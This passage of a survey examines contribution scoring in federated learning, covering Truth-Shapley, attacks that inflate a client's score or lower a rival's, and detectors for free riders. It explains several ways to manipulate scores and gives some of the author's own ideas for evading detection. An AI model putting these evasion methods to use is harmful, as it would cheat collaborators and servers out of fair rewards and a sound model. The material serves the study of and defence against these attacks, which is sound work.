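The second stage divides each client's score among its blocks, again with a Shapley value. The quality of a set of blocks is now the score the client would have received in the first stage if it had contributed only those blocks. Client 1 would have scored 35 with either block a or block b alone and 50 with both, so each block gets 25.

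The first stage is the client-level Shapley value from the first section, so a server that never divides a client's data was already safe from this attack under the same assumption. Truth-Shapley lets a server score blocks of a client's data while keeping that protection.

Zheng and colleagues proved that this block score is the only one with six properties. It is linear, and the scores of all blocks add up to the quality of the full model. The other four properties come from applying the Shapley value's symmetry and dummy properties separately to clients and to the blocks of a single client. Symmetry means that interchangeable players get equal scores. The dummy property means that a player that contributes the same amount to every coalition gets a score equal to what it achieves alone.

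Truth-Shapley does not guarantee symmetry between blocks that belong to different clients. Suppose client 1 holds blocks a and b, client 2 holds block c, and the three blocks are interchangeable. Any one block gives a quality of 60, any two give 80, and all three give 90. The ordinary Shapley value gives each block 30. Truth-Shapley assigns 55 to client 1 and 35 to client 2, so a and b get 27.5 each while c gets 35.

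This gives client 1 a reason to pose as two clients with one block each, because its combined score would then be 60. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* calls this a shell company attack and finds that existing ways of computing Shapley values for groups of data are vulnerable to it. Truth-Shapley's guarantee assumes a fixed list of clients, so it does not prevent clients from splitting.

Truth-Shapley requires fewer models than the Shapley value over all blocks, but the number still grows exponentially, on the order of $2^{N+M}$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $M$ is the largest number of blocks any client has. For three clients with three blocks each, Truth-Shapley needs the qualities of 79 coalitions, compared with 511 for the Shapley value over all blocks. If the server needs only client scores, seven coalitions are enough.

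In the experiments, the attack changed Truth-Shapley scores by 0.0% on every task. This is by design, because the attacking client misreports only where the weights indicate it would gain. Under Truth-Shapley, the only positive weights are on coalitions that already include all the client's data, so the attack has no effect. The experiments confirm the algebra but don't test Truth-Shapley against a client that uses a different strategy.

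For example, a client could move credit between its own blocks. If client 1 always trained on both blocks when asked for block a, but answered honestly for block b, their scores would change from 25 each to 32.5 for a and 17.5 for b. The client's total would remain 50, so the theorem would still hold. But a server that selected the highest-scoring blocks might choose block a because of its inflated score.

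Without an attack, Truth-Shapley selected data about as well as the Shapley value on average. Models trained on the highest-scoring blocks had an average quality of 63.8 with Truth-Shapley and 63.7 with the Shapley value. When the server kept all blocks with above-average scores, the averages were 66.1 with Truth-Shapley and 67.5 with the Shapley value. Differences were larger on individual tasks. On handwritten digits with FedAvg, keeping the above-average blocks gave an accuracy of 67.7% with Truth-Shapley and 77.9% with the Shapley value.

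### Does the guarantee cover poisoned training?

The theorem compares honest and dishonest behaviour only while the server computes scores, and it takes the global model as given. Zheng and colleagues say that their main assumption implicitly excludes poisoned datasets, because a client that wants a reward would not damage the model its reward depends on. They do not study clients who want both to damage the model and to inflate their scores, and leave that case to future research.

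Truth-Shapley would not single out such a client. Suppose client 1 poisons the main training, so that the global model's quality reaches 80 instead of 90, and then behaves honestly during scoring. Client 1's score falls from 50 to 45, and client 2's falls from 40 to 35. They share the loss equally because only the full model's quality has changed, which does not show who caused the drop.

A client might lose nothing by adding a backdoor, since it changes the model's answers only when a trigger is present. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) note that validation accuracy may not penalise data with backdoor triggers, though their own remedy concerns data submitted for training. The main experiments on Truth-Shapley used accuracy as the quality measure for every classification task.

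The assumption about a client's best data is also doubtful for a client that trained honestly. By the time scoring begins, the client has received the global model, which reflects everyone's data. When the server asks client 1 to train on a and b alone, client 1 could return the finished global model instead. The measured quality of {a, b} would then be 90 instead of 70, and client 1's Truth-Shapley score would rise from 50 to 60. A free rider with no data could also return the global model. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and their argument that a client would already have used anything better does not apply to the global model, which did not exist when training started.

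A client can also inflate its score earlier, during main training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* describes an attack in which one participant adds small batches of synthetic data to its training. The batches raise its measured contribution under several scoring methods while the global model stays as useful as before.

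## Optimising an update against the score, and attacks on a rival's score, 2025

An ACE attacker sees only past global models, so it has to predict the next aggregate. In September 2025, Pejo and colleagues studied a client that knows the validation set and the other clients' updates, and can therefore compute every score before it sends its own update. They designed two attacks for such a client. Self Improvement raises the attacker's own score, and Targeted Decrease lowers a chosen rival's.

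### Raising one's own score

Let $w_a$ be the model that attacker $a$ submits in a round, and $\phi_a$ its score for that round. Self Improvement looks for the submission with the highest score, which Pejo and colleagues treat as the one with the lowest loss on the validation set $D$:

$$\max_{w_a}\ \phi_a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \min_{w_a}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell(w_a, x)$$

Here $\ell(w_a, x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$. The right-hand side is ordinary training, except that the attacker trains on the server's validation set instead of its own data. (As printed, the formula averages over the attacker's own dataset, which would describe an honest client, but Pejo and colleagues explain that the attack depends on the validation set.)

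An attacker that can see the other updates scores higher by correcting the average than by submitting the best model. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, its loss is its squared distance from 1, and two other clients both send 0.5. An attacker that minimises the loss of its own model sends 1, which makes the equal-weight average 0.67 and gives the attacker a leave-one-out score of 0.14. If it sends 2 instead, its own model is no better than the starting one, but the average is exactly 1 and its score rises to 0.25.

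Pejo and colleagues tested the attack with five clients. They kept the group small because most scores shrink towards zero when many clients take part, and because few organisations join real collaborations of this kind. The clients trained a small network on ADULT, US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The server used FedAvg and scored clients by GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out. The attacker attacked either in a single round (2, 3 or 4) or in all rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. Self Improvement needed the whole validation set, and they did not have enough memory to run it on the larger image task used for Targeted Decrease.

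The table gives the results for attacks in all rounds. The last column divides the rise by the percentage to give a rough estimate of the attacker's honest score.

| Data | Scoring rule | Rise in score | Rise in per cent | Approximate honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | GTG-Shapley | 0.0044 | 236% | 0.0019 |
| IID | Leave-one-out | 0.0037 | 2,120% | 0.0002 |
| Non-IID | GTG-Shapley | 0.0198 | 39% | 0.0508 |
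| Non-IID | Leave-one-out | 0.0078 | 3,862% | 0.0002 |

The percentages are a poor guide to how much the attacker gained. The largest gain in the table has the smallest percentage. With IID data, the attacker gained slightly more under GTG-Shapley than under leave-one-out, but the percentage is nine times as high under leave-one-out because the honest score is close to zero, as in the data overvaluation attack. The leave-one-out percentage is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 1,556 percentage points around the 2,120%.

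The gains were significant at the 5% level in one-sided paired t-tests for 15 of the 16 combinations of data split, scoring rule and attacked round. The exception was GTG-Shapley in round 2 with non-IID data. With IID data, the other clients' leave-one-out scores hardly changed, while their GTG-Shapley scores often fell as the attacker's rose.

### Does the attacker deserve the higher score?

Pejo and colleagues call Self Improvement "especially insidious" because it corrupts the fairness of the rewards while improving the model. But they also doubt whether it should count as malicious, arguing that the client "does deserve the elevated score" because it supplies better updates by the measure everyone agreed on.

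This argument depends on what "better" means, because the attacker minimises the loss on the same validation set that the server uses to compute the scores. Pejo and colleagues report no measurements on fresh data, so their results show only that a client can do well on examples it has trained on, as almost any network can.

If the attacker's model had merely memorised the validation records, the improvement would vanish on a fresh test set, and the global model might even be worse. But the model could also have learned something general, because the validation records are real and correctly labelled. ADULT has just under 50,000 records. If the server had kept a fifth of them for validation, the five clients would have had about 8,000 each on average and the attacker nearly 10,000 more, so some real improvement is plausible.

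Even then, the credit would be misplaced, because the server already had those records and could have trained on them itself. The attacker would be rewarded for returning the server's own data in another form, and the server would have lost its only independent measure of the model's quality. The attacker deserves its score only if the clients agreed to reward low validation loss however it is achieved, and few would knowingly accept those terms.

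*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The paper cites an experiment in which choosing training data to match certain benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks but lowered performance on other tasks. It instead values a dataset by how much it reveals about the true parameters of the task. It calls a change to the data "strategic" if the new dataset depends on the true parameters only through the old one, as when someone deletes or duplicates records without outside information. Such a change cannot add knowledge, but it can raise a test score by making the data look more like the test set.

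To detect such changes, Chen and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the training and test data, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In their experiments on images and language preferences, this estimate fell when changes made the data less informative, whereas test scores sometimes rose. It would not catch Self Improvement, though, because a client that copies the test set has data that reveal everything about it. A simpler safeguard is to score clients on examples that none of them has seen.

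### Raising a score without the validation set

Pejo and colleagues left open whether an attacker could manage with substitute validation data, or with estimates of the honest updates based on past rounds. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* partly answers this, because its attacker is supposed to have only its own data, the global models and a decoder, which is a ready-made network that turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into images.

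In each round, the attacker picks classes that its own data lack and adjusts $z$ to make a small batch of images for them. If $g_z$ is the gradient that this batch produces and $g^\dagger$ is a reference direction, the attacker minimises

$$\big(1 - \cos(g_z, g^\dagger)\big) + \big|\,\|g_z\| - \|g^\dagger\|\,\big| + \mathrm{CE}(z)$$

The first term makes the batch push the model in the reference direction, and the second makes it push about as hard as an honest client would. The third is the usual classification loss, which keeps the images useful for training. The attacker then trains on its real and synthetic images together and sends the result. For $g^\dagger$ it can use the last change in the global model, as delta weights do. (A gradient points uphill and that change points downhill, so one of them needs its sign reversed.)

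The experiments used ten clients with images from only some of the classes, and the attacker was the client with the lowest honest score. Under FedSV, the attacker rose from last place to between second and seventh in nine combinations of three image datasets and three networks. Its share of the scores ended between 0.074 and 0.168, where the average is 0.1. One published configuration with leave-one-out scores shows a similar rise. A defence that trims outlying updates caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for a random guess.

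The synthetic images made the attack more effective than imitation alone. In one comparison, a last-placed client rose to seventh place, with a share of 0.105, by sending only the reference direction scaled to a normal length. With the full attack, it rose to fourth place, with a share of 0.163.

The attack did not always preserve the model's accuracy as well as the paper's summary suggests. Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1. The attacker may also need more information than the paper assumes, because the description of the full algorithm takes $g^\dagger$ from the middle of the honest updates, which the attacker is not supposed to see.

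This attacker deserves its score more than one that trains on the validation set. The decoder had learned from images of the same kind as the task's, so the synthetic batches may have added knowledge about classes that were scarce among the clients. That knowledge might be useful to the server, but the server would be rewarding the client for public knowledge as if it were the client's private data.

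### Lowering a rival's score

For Targeted Decrease, the attacker picks a victim $k$ and solves

$$\min_{w_a}\ \big[\phi_k + \gamma\,\|w_a\|^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(L(w) - L(w_{-a})\big)^2 < \varepsilon$$

The global model is $w$ with the attacker's submission and $w_{-a}$ without it, and $L$ is the loss. The term with $\gamma$ discourages very large submissions. The condition limits the damage to the global model. Pejo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.005, so the attacker may change the loss by at most about 0.07 in a round.

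A version of the one-number model shows how an attacker can lower one client's score without damaging the model. The victim V now sends 2 and a bystander B sends 0, as clients with different data might. The scores are leave-one-out.

| Attacker sends | V's score | B's score | Attacker's score | Loss of the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.60 | -0.04 | 0.04 |
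| 2.8 | -0.20 | 1.60 | -0.36 | 0.36 |

The attacker moves its update towards V's and so supplies what V would have supplied. This makes V redundant and B more valuable, because B is the only client left whose update pushes the model in the opposite direction. Sending 2.8 would lower V's score most, but it would raise the loss by 0.36, far beyond the limit.

If V and B had the same data and both sent 1, the attacker could not single out either of them, because their scores would be equal whatever it did. If the attacker sent anything other than 1, both scores would rise, since the model would depend more on V and B.

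Pejo and colleagues tested Targeted Decrease on ADULT and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. Knowing 1 to 3% of the validation set was enough for the attack to work. A sample that small can show roughly how a submission will affect a score, though it is too small to train a good model. The table gives the average size of the change in the victim's score when the attack ran in every round.

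| Task and data | Leave-one-out | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| ADULT, IID | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ADULT, non-IID | 0.258 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 0.415 | 1.083 |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 0.861 | 1.443 |

As in the one-number model, the attack worked better when the clients' data differed. All 16 tests with non-IID data were significant. With IID data, seven of the eight tests on Fashion-MNIST were significant, but most of those on ADULT were not. Pejo and colleagues used two-sided tests here because the attacker sees only part of the validation set, so it can miscalculate and even help its victim.

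Lowering a rival's score can require much less knowledge than raising the attacker's own, and the change can be much larger. On ADULT with non-IID data, the victim's leave-one-out score fell by 0.258, while Self Improvement raised the attacker's by only 0.008.

In every case, the attacker's own score fell by more than the victim's, partly because of the limit on damage. The quantity $L(w_{-a}) - L(w)$ is the attacker's own leave-one-out score, so an attacker that keeps the change in loss below 0.07 also keeps its own score below 0.07, even if an honest update would have scored higher. A client paid in proportion to its score would lose money by attacking. The attack makes sense only for a client that gains in some other way, for example if a low score gets its competitor expelled.

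Repeating the attack also ruins the model. Pejo and colleagues found that the loss diverged over several rounds and concluded that a server could detect the attack by monitoring performance. The limit doesn't prevent this because it only compares two models that start from the same point in each round. Each round allows a further rise of up to 0.07 on a model that earlier attacks have already damaged, so ten rounds could add 0.7. An attacker that struck only once would be much harder to detect, and attacks in single rounds already produced significant drops.

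Neither attack has been tested against a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Pejo and colleagues deliberately left out that test, reasoning that ACE, which they consider weaker, had already evaded such defences, and that rules built to catch harmful updates would miss helpful ones. The second reason is reasonable for Self Improvement but hardly applies to Targeted Decrease, whose updates do harm the model.

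### Aggregation rules and honest scores

A server that adopts a robust rule may change the scores even if nobody cheats. Pejo and colleagues examined this separately, on CIFAR-10 with five clients, GTG-Shapley and ADP. They compared FedAvg with Krum, which keeps a single client's update, and with three other rules:

- **FedProx** adds a penalty to each client's training loss that grows with the distance between its local model and the global model.
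- **FedNova** adjusts each update for the amount of local training behind it, so that clients with faster machines do not dominate.
- **Zeno** tests each update on trusted data, subtracts a penalty for size, and averages those that reduce the loss most.

With non-IID data, FedProx and FedNova made little practical difference to ADP. In the most uneven split, no client's share of the scores moved by more than 0.001, although some of these shifts were statistically significant because ADP hardly varies between runs. GTG-Shapley shares moved more but were also noisier. The client with 51.1% of the data ranked last under FedAvg, with a share of 0.187, and first under FedProx, with 0.215. The standard deviation was 0.030 both times, and no client's GTG-Shapley share changed significantly in that split. This evidence is weaker than the paper's claim of substantial distortion suggests.

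Krum and Zeno produced stranger results when one of the five clients trained on false labels. ADP always ranked this client last. Under GTG-Shapley, its share was 0.192 with FedAvg, 0.198 with Krum and 0.210 with Zeno, and with Zeno it ranked ahead of all four honest clients. Pejo and colleagues explain that GTG-Shapley evaluates the attacker's update only after the aggregation rule has filtered it. If Krum discards the bad update, adding the attacker to a coalition changes nothing, so the attacker scores zero instead of getting a negative score. An honest client whose update Krum discards also scores zero. However, the standard deviations were about 0.04, so the order of the five clients could easily be due to chance.

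Krum also distorted ADP's ranking in another test, where client 1 had correct labels and the share of randomly reassigned labels rose by 25 percentage points per client, reaching 100% for client 5. Under FedAvg, ADP ranked the clients in exactly the right order. Under Krum, the two clients with the worst labels scored highest, client 4 with 0.219 and client 5 with 0.212, while client 1 scored lowest with 0.188. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing among clients that were nearly all bad. Krum's aggregate is one client's update, so that client has a perfect cosine similarity to it and gets the best ADP score for the round.

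Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) had already carried out a much larger analysis before Pejo and colleagues called theirs the first systematic one. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* compared per-round Shapley values under eight aggregation rules on four image collections, using more than 20,000 training runs with three or five honest clients each. In some runs with three clients, a client's share of the total reward differed by as much as 50 percentage points between two rules.

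Geimer and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing each client's share of the reward with its share of the data, which is reasonable when clients differ mainly in how much data they hold. No aggregation rule was best in every setting, but Krum was clearly the worst. On CIFAR-100, with very uneven amounts of data and two local passes per round, the largest error for any client averaged 51 percentage points under Krum and 5 under FedAvg.

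Clients therefore have reason to bargain over the choice of rule. If they expect two rules to produce similar models but different rewards, each will favour the rule that rewards it more. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, propose to avoid the choice by averaging. The server picks one of five rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training many times (30 per scenario in the tests), and gives each client its average share.

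The scores from these runs varied at most a quarter as much as scores from eight fixed rules. Part of that improvement comes from the choice of rules, because the eight fixed rules included Krum and the five random ones did not. The average scores also came closer to the clients' shares of the data in 32 of 36 settings, though narrowing the gap by more than a third in only three of them.

Geimer and colleagues did not test FedRandom against dishonest clients. Averaging reduces random variation, but an attacker that raises its score in every run raises its average too.

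### Scoring qualities other than accuracy

All of these scores measure how much a client helps the model to predict correctly. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, also scored clients on three other qualities. For a model $M$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fairness} &= 1 - \big|\Pr[M(x)=c \mid x \in G] - \Pr[M(x)=c \mid x \notin G]\big| \\
\text{reliability} &= 1 - \Pr[M(x) \ne M(x+n)] \\
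\text{resilience} &= 1 - \Pr[M(x) \ne M(x+a) \mid M(x)=y]
\end{aligned}$$

Fairness measures whether the model assigns an outcome $c$, such as a high income, equally often inside and outside a protected group $G$. Reliability is the chance that random noise $n$ leaves the prediction unchanged. Resilience is the chance that a correct prediction, with true label $y$, stays correct after a small change $a$ that an adversary chose to cause a mistake. The server can replace accuracy with any of these measures and compute GTG-Shapley or leave-one-out scores as before.

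Pejo tried this on census records, photographs and film reviews, with groups of four and 20 clients. Under GTG-Shapley with 20 clients, the ranking by accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the other rankings, with every correlation between -0.08 and 0.08. With four clients, 11 of the 16 correlations were above 0.1 in absolute value. Under leave-one-out, the clients that helped accuracy most on photographs tended to help resilience least, with a correlation of -0.55 among 20 clients with non-IID data. A payment based on accuracy alone would therefore underpay some clients that make the model safer to use.

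These experiments involved no cheating. Pejo cites ACE and a 2026 conference paper, *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning*, as evidence that clients can manipulate scores. The conference paper is the September 2025 study of Self Improvement and Targeted Decrease under a slightly different title, so it does not independently confirm that study's results.

Adding more qualities would not by itself make scores harder to manipulate. A model that gives the same answer to every input has perfect fairness, reliability and resilience by these formulas. In the photograph tests, reliability and resilience were about 0.9 after the first round, when the model had learned little, and fell to between 0.05 and 0.3 as its accuracy improved. A client that held back the model's learning could therefore earn credit for reliability and resilience, unless the server gave enough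 weight to accuracy.

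## Detecting clients that did not train, 2022 to 2026

The defences that Xu and colleagues tried on ACE compare clients' updates with one another, so an update close to the average passes easily. A server can instead look for signs that a client trained at all. This seems more promising because an ACE attacker usually skips training. However, the researchers who built such detectors tested them only on free riders that sent simpler fake updates.

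### Counting which parameters move

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, introduced WEF-Defense, named after the "weight evolving frequency" it measures. Each client sends a record of its training along with its update. The record has one count, $F_j$, for each parameter $j$ in the network's second-to-last layer. After each step of local training, the client raises the count of every parameter that has just changed by more than the layer's average:

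$$F_j \leftarrow F_j + 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |w_j^{\text{new}} - w_j^{\text{old}}| > \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average size of the changes in that step. In real training, the data repeatedly change some parameters and hardly affect others, so the counts form a pattern that honest clients largely share. A free rider that returns the model unchanged has only zero counts. One that makes up a final update has only a starting model and a final model, with no steps in between, so each of its counts is either zero or the maximum.

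For each client, the server measures the average distance and average cosine similarity between its counts and those of the other clients, as well as its mean count. For each of these three measures, it calculates how far each client is from the group's average and scales these deviations so that they sum to 1 across all clients. It then adds up each client's three scaled deviations and flags every client within 0.05 of the highest total. This rule always flags at least one client, even if everyone has trained. Flagged clients receive a separate model built only from their own updates.

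Chen and colleagues tested WEF-Defense on five datasets with ten clients, of which one to nine were free riders. The server needed one round to identify free riders that sent random or disguised updates and three rounds to identify those that used delta weights. RFFL, which scores clients by their similarity to the aggregate, did not identify the delta-weight free riders in any of the 40 settings. Xu and Lyu had not run this test when they proposed RFFL as a remedy for free riding.

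The main measure was the accuracy of the best model a free rider could obtain. With one free rider using delta weights on handwritten digits (IID data), this was 98.1% under FedAvg, 87.7% under RFFL and 9.5% under WEF-Defense, which is about the same as random guessing. WEF-Defense was less effective on bank marketing data, where three free riders using delta weights still obtained 70.0% accuracy, compared with 82.9% without a defence and 50% by guessing.

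### Clients that stop training partway

WEF-Defense adds up the counts over all rounds, so a client that trains honestly at first can stop training later and still appear honest. Motoki Nakamura of Fujitsu demonstrated this in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, where three of ten clients trained for two rounds and then switched to delta weights. WEF-Defense's F1-scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.78 on four datasets. The F1-score combines the share of free riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Using only the current round's counts helped against most other attacks, but the scores for delta weights still ranged from 0.10 to 0.70.

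Nakamura also designed a better disguise. The free rider divides the last change in the global model into equal parts, adds one part plus a little noise at each simulated training step, and counts the changes as an honest client would. Its counts are then no longer all zero or the maximum.

Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, exploits the fact that the server has the same old global models as the free rider. In each round, the server works out the counts $F_g$ that delta weights would produce and compares them with each client's counts $F_i$:

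$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\|F_i - F_g\| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high $\gamma_i$ suggests that the client copied the global model's last change. To catch random fakes as well, the server computes the WEF-Defense deviation from the current round alone. It then uses both scores to sort the clients into two clusters. If the clusters are not clearly separate, it accuses nobody. Otherwise, it suspects the cluster further from typical behaviour and flags all its members if at least half of them exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

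In the main tests, one of ten clients stopped training after two rounds. The average F1-score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations of dataset, data split and attack. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, S2-WEF scored 0.984 against delta weights, while WEF-Defense without accumulated counts scored zero. S2-WEF also worked with up to 40% free riders and, in separate tests, with up to 50 clients.

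The lowest score, 0.861, was on non-IID census records. In one of the five runs, an honest client's counts resembled the simulated ones, and the server flagged it. False alarms were most common when there were no free riders. The server then flagged 8.8% of honest clients per round on census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, so it excluded nearly one of the ten clients in a typical round. With a free rider using the new disguise on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged a client only about once for every 27 correct detections. This is probably because a free rider forms the outlying cluster when one is present, and an unusual honest client fills it otherwise.

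S2-WEF leaves flagged updates out of the average but still sends every client the new global model. Withholding payment from flagged clients would require a separate rule that accounts for false alarms.

### Looking for traces of data

*FRIDA*, by Pol Recasens and colleagues, uses privacy attacks to detect clients that did not train. These attacks were a threat to honest clients because they extract information about the training data from an update. If an update contains no such information, the client may not have trained. The first two of FRIDA's four tests use "canaries", 100 labelled examples that the server sends out each round for every client to train on.

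- **Canary loss.** The server measures the loss of each client's model on the canaries and flags clients whose loss is unusual for the group.
- **Canary similarity.** In a large network, the gradients of different examples are nearly at right angles, so an update resembles only the examples behind it. The server compares the update with the gradients of the canaries and of examples it did not send. It flags the client if a statistical test finds no difference.
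- **Consistency.** The server infers the mix of classes in the client's data from the changes to the network's last layer. It flags clients whose inferred mix changes by an unusual amount from one round to the next.
- **Diversity.** An update made of noise suggests an even mix of classes, and a copied aggregate suggests the average mix of all clients. The server flags clients whose inferred mix is unusually close to a blend of these two.

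A score is "unusual" if it is more than one standard deviation from the clients' average. This is a strict limit, because about a third of honest clients would exceed it if their scores were normally distributed.

Recasens and colleagues trained an image network with eight clients that held 4,000 photographs each. The table shows F1-scores with one free rider, which reused the last global update and adjusted its length and noise to match honest updates. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last row shows scores for a simple comparison method that flags updates of unusual length.

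| Test | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, strongly non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Canary similarity | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Length of update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

When data was strongly non-IID, most of FRIDA's tests failed on CIFAR-10, and only the diversity test still worked on CIFAR-100. FRIDA's advantage over simpler methods also depends on the attack. Against the delta weights attack with added noise, on CIFAR-10 with IID data, the simpler method of measuring the update's length scored 0.98, while FRIDA's tests scored between 0.71 and 0.89.

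Honest clients can protect their data with local differential privacy, which limits the size of their updates and adds noise. This also hides the traces that FRIDA uses for detection. With this noise, the canary tests never scored above 0.25. Recasens and colleagues recommend the consistency and diversity tests in this case, and consistency stayed between 0.57 and 0.98. Diversity stayed at 0.88 or higher against two of the three attacks but fell to between 0.16 and 0.39 against delta weights.

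A free rider with some computing power can also train only on the canaries. Free riders that did this passed the similarity test, but their canary loss still differed from that of honest clients. *FLET* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes test tasks to discourage free riding.

### Training on synthetic data

A client could avoid these detectors by training on made-up data. *Deceptive Synthetic Updates* (Lee, Gong and Kang, 2025) tried this with recordings of brain activity, which the global model had to classify by sleep stage. The free rider cuts each of its recordings into short pieces and uses a ready-made forecasting model to predict what follows each piece. It joins the predictions into a new recording, keeps the original label, and trains on the result as an honest client would.

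With 100 honest clients, the global model reached 77.4% accuracy under FedAvg. When 30 of the 100 were free riders that used synthetic recordings, accuracy changed by less than 1% in relative terms. With 70 free riders, it fell by a relative 4.1% to 9.5%, depending on the forecasting model. When all 100 clients used synthetic recordings, accuracy was 28% to 45% across six training methods, so most of the useful training came from the honest clients.

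Lee and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the global model stayed accurate, but they did not test it against a free-rider detector. A detector would probably have found little, because the client performs real training steps, could train on canaries like everyone else, and uses the real mix of labels. Shapley values computed by retraining a model for each coalition might do better, since coalitions made up only of free riders would produce poor models.

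This free rider is also unusual because it needs real recordings, real labels and as much computing as an honest client. The attack would therefore suit a hospital that wants to keep its patients' recordings out of the training, but not a client without data. The decoder attack in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* gives a client more reason to train on synthetic data, because the attack raises the client's score.

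Chen and Li (2026), at Wilfrid Laurier University, report that disguised updates that add nothing to the model can still earn contribution scores of about 15 to 20% under common scoring methods. Their summary of the research does not give the number of clients, so the scores are hard to interpret. A score of 20% would be an equal share among five clients, but twice an equal share among ten.

### Would they catch ACE?

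None of these experiments tested an update designed to predict the next aggregate. The closest were delta weights and Nakamura's disguised version of them, so what follows is inference.

An ACE client has no training steps to count, so it would have to invent its counts. If it derived them from its prediction, S2-WEF might well flag it, because the prediction is the last change in the global model plus a correction. A large correction would weaken the match. The ACE formula needs only past global models, so the server could also run it and look for clients whose updates nearly match the result. The attacker could hide by adding noise, but this would lower its contribution score, as it would with a detector that looks for updates close to the average.

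The attacker in ACE could get around the counts more easily. It usually has some data, even if its quality is poor, so it could train on that data, send the genuine counts, and attach the predicted update. Neither WEF-Defense nor S2-WEF checks that the update came from the training that produced the counts. The attacker would no longer save computing time, but it would keep the higher score it wants.

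FRIDA's canary tests should flag a plain ACE update, because the attacker predicts it from rounds that came before the server sent the canaries. A short extra round of training on the canaries would probably defeat the similarity test, as it did for the free rider described above. The diversity test looks more promising, because an update that imitates the aggregate should appear to come from data with the average mix of classes, which is one of the signs the test checks for. The test scored 0.61 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100 against delta weights, and ACE's better prediction should resemble the average at least as closely. An attacker could respond by blending the prediction with an honest update.

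### When the server sees only sums

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see the sum of the updates but no single one. It rules out FRIDA, whose tests all examine individual updates. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that knows the clients' identities and one that sees the updates. WEF-Defense and S2-WEF analyse only the counts, so clients could in principle send these openly and keep their updates secret. The counts would still reveal something about each client's training, and the server would be even less able to check them. Secure aggregation also blocks scoring methods that need individual updates, such as FedSV and RFFL.

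*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) recovers some of this information by testing groups of clients. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups and receives one summed update from each. With five clients, for example, the groups could be {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If only the second group produces a bad model, client 2 is the likely culprit, because the other groups include every other client. The server chooses the groups so that no combination of one round's sums reveals any one client's update.

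The best method tested compares the groups' models in pairs, within a round and between neighbouring rounds. Each member of the better group gains a point, each member of the worse group loses one, and the points add up over training. The tests had 15 clients, of which one to seven trained on false labels. The F1-score for finding them was 0.97 to 1.00 with IID images. With non-IID data, it was 0.72 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 to 0.91 on photographs of skin lesions. A cosine-similarity detector with access to every update did slightly better with IID data but scored only 0.38 to 0.74 on non-IID CIFAR-10.

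The points also work as contribution scores. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave each client a different share of wrong labels and checked whether the points ranked the clients correctly. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.79 for the points and 0.61 for leave-one-out scores. With IID data, leave-one-out scores did better, at 0.996 compared with 0.94 for the points.

Testing in many rounds weakens the privacy protection. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so a server that regroups the clients might combine sums from different rounds to isolate one client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave this problem open.

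They did not test free riders or ACE, and group comparisons might reward an ACE attacker. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the average of 14 honest updates, and the attacker sends exactly that average. A group of three honest clients and the attacker would then have a loss 17.5% lower, on average, than a group of four honest clients, because the attacker's update pulls the group towards the best model. The attacker's groups would therefore tend to win their comparisons and earn the attacker points.

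## Scoring rules designed for selfish clients, 2024 to 2026

If clients could not gain by cheating, a server would not need to detect it. Truth-Shapley, the two-stage Shapley value from 2025, applies this idea to clients that misreport their data during scoring. Several other rules apply it to clients that misstate their costs, misreport their own scores, or submit updates without doing any work.

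### FACT: an entry fee and a lottery

Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, start from the reason clients free ride. They measure a client's loss as the error of the model it receives plus the cost of the data it uses. For a client that trains alone on $m$ examples, each costing $c$ to collect and process, this is

$$\frac{K}{m} + c\,m$$

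where $K$ is a constant that depends on the training. The loss is lowest at $m^* = \sqrt{K/c}$. In a group whose other members use $M$ examples, the first term shrinks to $K/(m+M)$.

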